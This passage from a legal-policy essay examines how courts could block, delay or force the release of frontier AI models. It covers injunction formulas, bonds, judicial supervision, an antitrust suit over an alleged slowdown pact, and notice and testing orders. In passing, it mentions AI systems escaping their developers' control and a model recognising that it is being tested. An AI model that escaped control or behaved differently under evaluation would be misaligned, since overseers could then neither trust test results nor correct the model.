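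A plaintiff in federal court can try to avoid this by treating publication itself as the irreparable harm, since it is certain and permanent. Judges already reason this way about secrets. In 1989 Justice Thurgood Marshall suspended an order to disclose government records partly because disclosure would have left the Supreme Court with nothing to decide. This is a good argument for a pause of days or weeks while a judge reads the evidence, but a weaker one for a ban lasting until trial, because losing the chance to sue matters only if the lawsuit could have prevented harm.

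Posner's formula, like the Hand formula, stops being useful when the feared loss is human extinction, because even a tiny probability of it outweighs any harm from delay. A judge could avoid this problem by requiring coherent evidence of the danger, as the German court did in the collider case.

Posner said that his formula only summarized what judges already did and wasn't a new legal standard. Other judges still disliked it. In the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, also from 1986, Judge Hubert Will called it "intellectually diverting" and defended the traditional test. In a release case, the formula is mainly useful for showing which numbers matter. Posner let judges add harm to outsiders on either side, which can reverse the result for a dual-use model. If the delay also cost defenders $12 billion in attacks they could have prevented, wrongly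 granting the order would cost $14 billion. The expected cost of that error would be $11.2 billion, so the judge should refuse the order.

### Precise terms and a bond

Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an injunction to give its reasons and to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids or requires, without referring to another document. A company that disobeys can face heavy fines, so it needs to know what counts as disobeying. In 1967 the Supreme Court threw out an order that told a dockworkers' union to comply with an arbitrator's award, because the order did not make clear what the union had to do.

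"Do not publish the weights of this model" easily meets that standard, but "Do not deploy systems that can escape their developers' control" doesn't, because the developer may not know whether its system can do so. A judge could be more precise by using the threshold in SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Engineers can check that number, but it measures the size of the training run rather than how dangerous the model is, and a company could train a dangerous model just below it.

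Rule 65 also requires private plaintiffs to post security, usually a bond, to compensate the defendant if the injunction turns out to be wrong. The distributor in Posner's case posted $5 million. Federal judges often ask public-interest groups for very little. California's statute, however, requires private plaintiffs to provide an undertaking, which works like a bond, and judges are supposed to base the amount on the damage the order might do. For a freeze on several AI companies, the amount could reach billions of dollars, far more than any nonprofit could raise. The state doesn't have to post an undertaking, so the attorney general can seek an interim order much more easily than a private group can.

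### Supervising "stop until it is safe"

The freeze that four nonprofits requested in November 2026 would need a condition for ending, and the obvious one is that the companies make their models safe. To apply it, a judge would need to know what each new model can do, whether its safeguards hold, how well the company protects the weights, and who would get access. She would have to reassess a model whenever the company changed it significantly. If five companies each had a new model ready every three months, she would have 20 decisions to make a year. At two weeks each, the hearings would take 40 weeks a year.

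The Harvard legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that some problems don't suit courts. *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, published in 1978 after his death, argues that courts are distinctive because the people affected can present evidence and arguments. This works badly for what he called polycentric problems, whose parts all affect one another. He compared them to a spider's web, in which a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others. One of his examples was a collector who left her paintings to two museums in equal shares. Whether a museum should get one painting depends on which others it gets, so a judge can't decide on each painting separately.

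Decisions about releasing models have the same structure. Delaying one company's model changes what its rivals release, how hard they compete on safety, which tools defenders have, and how much time software makers have to fix flaws. Most of the people affected aren't in the courtroom. Fuller predicted that a judge in this position would either see the order fail, quietly consult outsiders and guess at facts, or redefine the problem as one a court can solve.

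Judges in release cases have mostly redefined the problem, often with good results. Judge Lin, for example, examined the steps the government had skipped and its motives instead of deciding how far a military should trust an AI supplier. Fuller also accepted that almost every case is polycentric to some degree. An order to isolate a test environment affects a few other things, while a freeze on frontier AI affects nearly everything in the industry.

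Donald Horowitz, a lawyer and political scientist, made a more practical criticism in *The Courts and Social Policy* (1977). Horowitz argued that courts see only the disputes brought to them, in whatever order they arrive. They are good at establishing what happened between two parties but much worse at predicting how institutions will behave, and they have no routine way of checking whether an order worked. One of his examples was a 1971 ruling in which Judge Wright, who later dealt with the frost bacteria, told schools in Washington DC to equalise spending on teachers to within 5 per cent. Officials complied largely by moving specialist staff, such as music teachers, between schools, which did little for the poor children the ruling was meant to help.

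Abram Chayes, another Harvard law professor, defended judges who take on such work. In *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (1976), he observed that American judges were already supervising schools, prisons and hospitals for years at a time. He thought they had advantages, since they are independent of the politicians who let the problem develop and can adapt an order as circumstances change. The parties also have strong reasons to bring judges information, and usually negotiate most of the order themselves.

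The litigation over California's prisons supports Chayes, with a qualification. In *Brown v. Plata* (2011), the Supreme Court upheld an order to cut the prison population to 137.5 per cent of design capacity, after other orders had failed to fix medical care so poor that prisoners were dying. The lower court had chosen the midpoint between two proposals, 130 and 145 per cent. Anyone could check compliance by counting prisoners, and the state met the target in 2015. A judge supervising frontier AI has no equivalent figure, because a model's safety can't be measured by a simple count.

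### The Microsoft committee

The best model for technical supervision comes from the antitrust case that the US government and several states brought against Microsoft. Among other things, the 2002 judgment required the company to license the protocols that let Windows computers communicate with its servers, so that competitors could make compatible products. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly couldn't check Microsoft's documents herself, and a technical committee of three software experts checked them for the government plaintiffs.

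The plaintiffs chose one expert, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. No one who had worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the previous year was eligible. The experts had offices at Microsoft's headquarters, could read its source code and interview its staff, and hired engineers to help, all at Microsoft's expense. Some of the engineers tested the documents by trying to write working software from them. Unlike a special master, the committee made no rulings. Neither side could use its findings in court or call its members as witnesses. This made it easier for Microsoft's staff to speak openly, but the government would have had to prove any violation separately.

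The committee found so many faults that in 2006 Microsoft agreed to rewrite much of the documentation. The judgment was supposed to last five years, but the judge extended it twice, until May 2011. Critics doubted that it did much for competition even then. But the committee could do its job, because a document either lets an engineer build a working product or doesn't. The judge had to step in only occasionally.

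A similar committee could check whether an AI company isolates its tests, watches its agents and follows its own framework. It would need to work much faster, because Microsoft took years to fix documents about products that changed slowly. No committee could tell a judge when frontier AI in general was safe, because its members would have no agreed test.

### Orders to publish

Some claimants want to force a release, as Musk did in 2024 when he asked for an order that OpenAI keep publishing its technology. In these cases, wrongly granting the order is the mistake that cannot be undone. If the illustrative figures are swapped, so that wrongly granting the order does $50 billion of harm and wrongly refusing it does $2 billion, the claimant would need more than a 96 per cent chance of winning at trial.

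The law already tends to make a release harder to force than to block, which is appropriate for model weights. In the Ninth Circuit, a plaintiff who wants a preliminary order making someone act, rather than refrain, must show that the law and the facts clearly favour the plaintiff. In California's state courts, appealing an order to act usually suspends it automatically, while an order not to act stays in force. A developer ordered to publish its weights could therefore withhold them during an appeal, but one ordered not to publish them would have to keep waiting.

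A judge who thinks a claimant deserves access doesn't have to order publication. Microsoft shared its protocols with companies that signed a licence, and an AI company could similarly give a claimant's researchers supervised access to a model on its own servers.

### A lawsuit against slowing down

On 18 September 2026, paying users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI business) and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes four named plaintiffs who want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, the users come from Florida and California.

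The plaintiffs say most of the agreement was made on 12 September. Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis each publicly agreed. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

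The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*), which may not be enough to show an illegal agreement. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by rivals doesn't by itself suggest one. In his essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to allow some safety conversations, which suggests that he thought such talks were risky and was waiting for permission. Altman's reply that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption helps the plaintiffs more. If the case reaches discovery, private messages should show whether the companies made a deal, and judges are used to deciding that sort of question.

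*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reported in early October that the case was still at the complaint stage and that no judge had certified the class. In the month the case was filed, a federal judge in California dismissed an antitrust claim by ChatGPT users against Microsoft, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. That claim concerned OpenAI's exclusive use of Microsoft's cloud computing, not a deal to slow down, so it's only a rough guide to the slowdown case.

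If the companies did agree, safety would be a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court replied that such arguments belong in Congress. Courts have sometimes been a little more receptive. In *Wilk v. AMA*, chiropractors sued the American Medical Association for telling doctors not to work with them, and courts let the association argue that it was protecting patients. It lost because it hadn't shown that a less restrictive policy would have failed. The Seventh Circuit upheld an injunction that required the association to publicise the order widely.

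The AI subscribers could say that each company also had a less restrictive choice, which was to slow down alone. The companies have some evidence that slowing down alone is unrealistic. According to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026), in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to delay potentially dangerous research by itself when it believed it had no significant lead over a competitor. But the engineers' case suggests that a judge would refuse to weigh the danger of racing against the harm to customers. She would avoid a forecast that she would make badly, but an agreement could then be illegal even if it made everyone safer.

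Successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses and seek an injunction. A judge could forbid the companies to coordinate their pace, but she couldn't sensibly order any of them to release a model by a certain date, because each would still be free to wait on its own. Even so, an order against coordination could discourage caution. A company that postponed a release soon after a rival did would have to prove that it had decided independently, and its lawyers might advise it to say nothing about its reasons.

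These four companies are also defendants in the nonprofits' suit. If the judge in that suit ordered a freeze, obeying her wouldn't be an agreement between rivals. A settlement in which the companies all promised to pause might be, since the Supreme Court held in 2013 that settling a lawsuit can violate antitrust law. Congress could remove the problem with an antitrust exemption, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would agree to it.

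### Narrower orders

In the sonar case, Roberts pointed out that the groups' real complaint was about a missing study, which a judge could order without stopping the exercises. A judge in a release case can often do something similar.

| Order | What the judge has to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before release | Whether the company gave it on time | Useless unless someone can act on it in time |
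| Outside testing | Whether the testers got the version, time and access the order required | The testers may miss something, or the model may recognise the test |
| Staged access | Who has access at each stage | Someone has to decide when to widen it |
| Incident reports | Whether they match the company's logs | They arrive after the incident |

An order requiring notice before release is the least burdensome, and it matters most for weights. American merger law offers a precedent. Until the 1970s, the government could win a merger case only to find that the companies had long since combined their factories and staff. In one case about a gas pipeline, separating them took 17 years. Since the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger have had to tell the government and usually wait 30 days, so officials can go to court before the companies combine. A judge could similarly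 order a company to give the plaintiffs' lawyers 30 days' notice before it publishes weights. If weights count partly as speech, a short fixed delay would also be much easier to defend than an open-ended ban.

Outside testing works best during that period, with the questions agreed beforehand. Staged access suits a model that finds software flaws, because the makers of widely used programs can fix the flaws before everyone else gets the model. A judge can tie the move to the next stage to a date, or to the completion of a listed test if both sides have had a chance to argue about the list, but she shouldn't base it on her own assessment of the danger. Incident reports do little to prevent the first accident, but they give her evidence if the plaintiff asks for a stronger order.

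None of these orders would stop a company from completing every required step and then releasing a dangerous model. A plaintiff who feared that would have to return to court with the test results and ask for a halt, but the judge would then be ruling on a particular model with evidence about it.

### Models from abroad

An American judge's order binds only the parties to the case and people who help them break it. Learned Hand wrote in 1930 that a court "cannot lawfully enjoin the world at large", however broadly it words its decree. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have published the weights of capable models. Starting a case against a Chinese developer can be slow. In December 2025, Sustainable Tech Partner noted that Disney and other studios were still trying to deliver their copyright complaint to the Chinese AI company MiniMax.

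A judge might have more success with American companies that host or sell access to a foreign model. But an order against the developer doesn't bind a host that acts independently, so the plaintiff would need a separate claim against the host. Orders that reach across borders can also meet resistance. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that Google remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. Within months, a federal judge in California blocked enforcement of the order in the United States.

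Foreign releases also reduce the value of a domestic order. Suppose the $50 billion of harm in the earlier example would build up evenly over two years. If a foreign company will publish an equally capable model in six months, an injunction prevents only the $12.5 billion of harm that would occur before then. With a 20 per cent chance of winning, the expected cost of refusing is $2.5 billion, still more than the $1.6 billion cost of granting. If the foreign release is three months away, the expected cost of refusing falls to $1.25 billion, and the judge should refuse. The break-even point is just under four months. If most of the harm comes early, before software makers have fixed the flaws that the model finds, even a shorter delay could be worth ordering.
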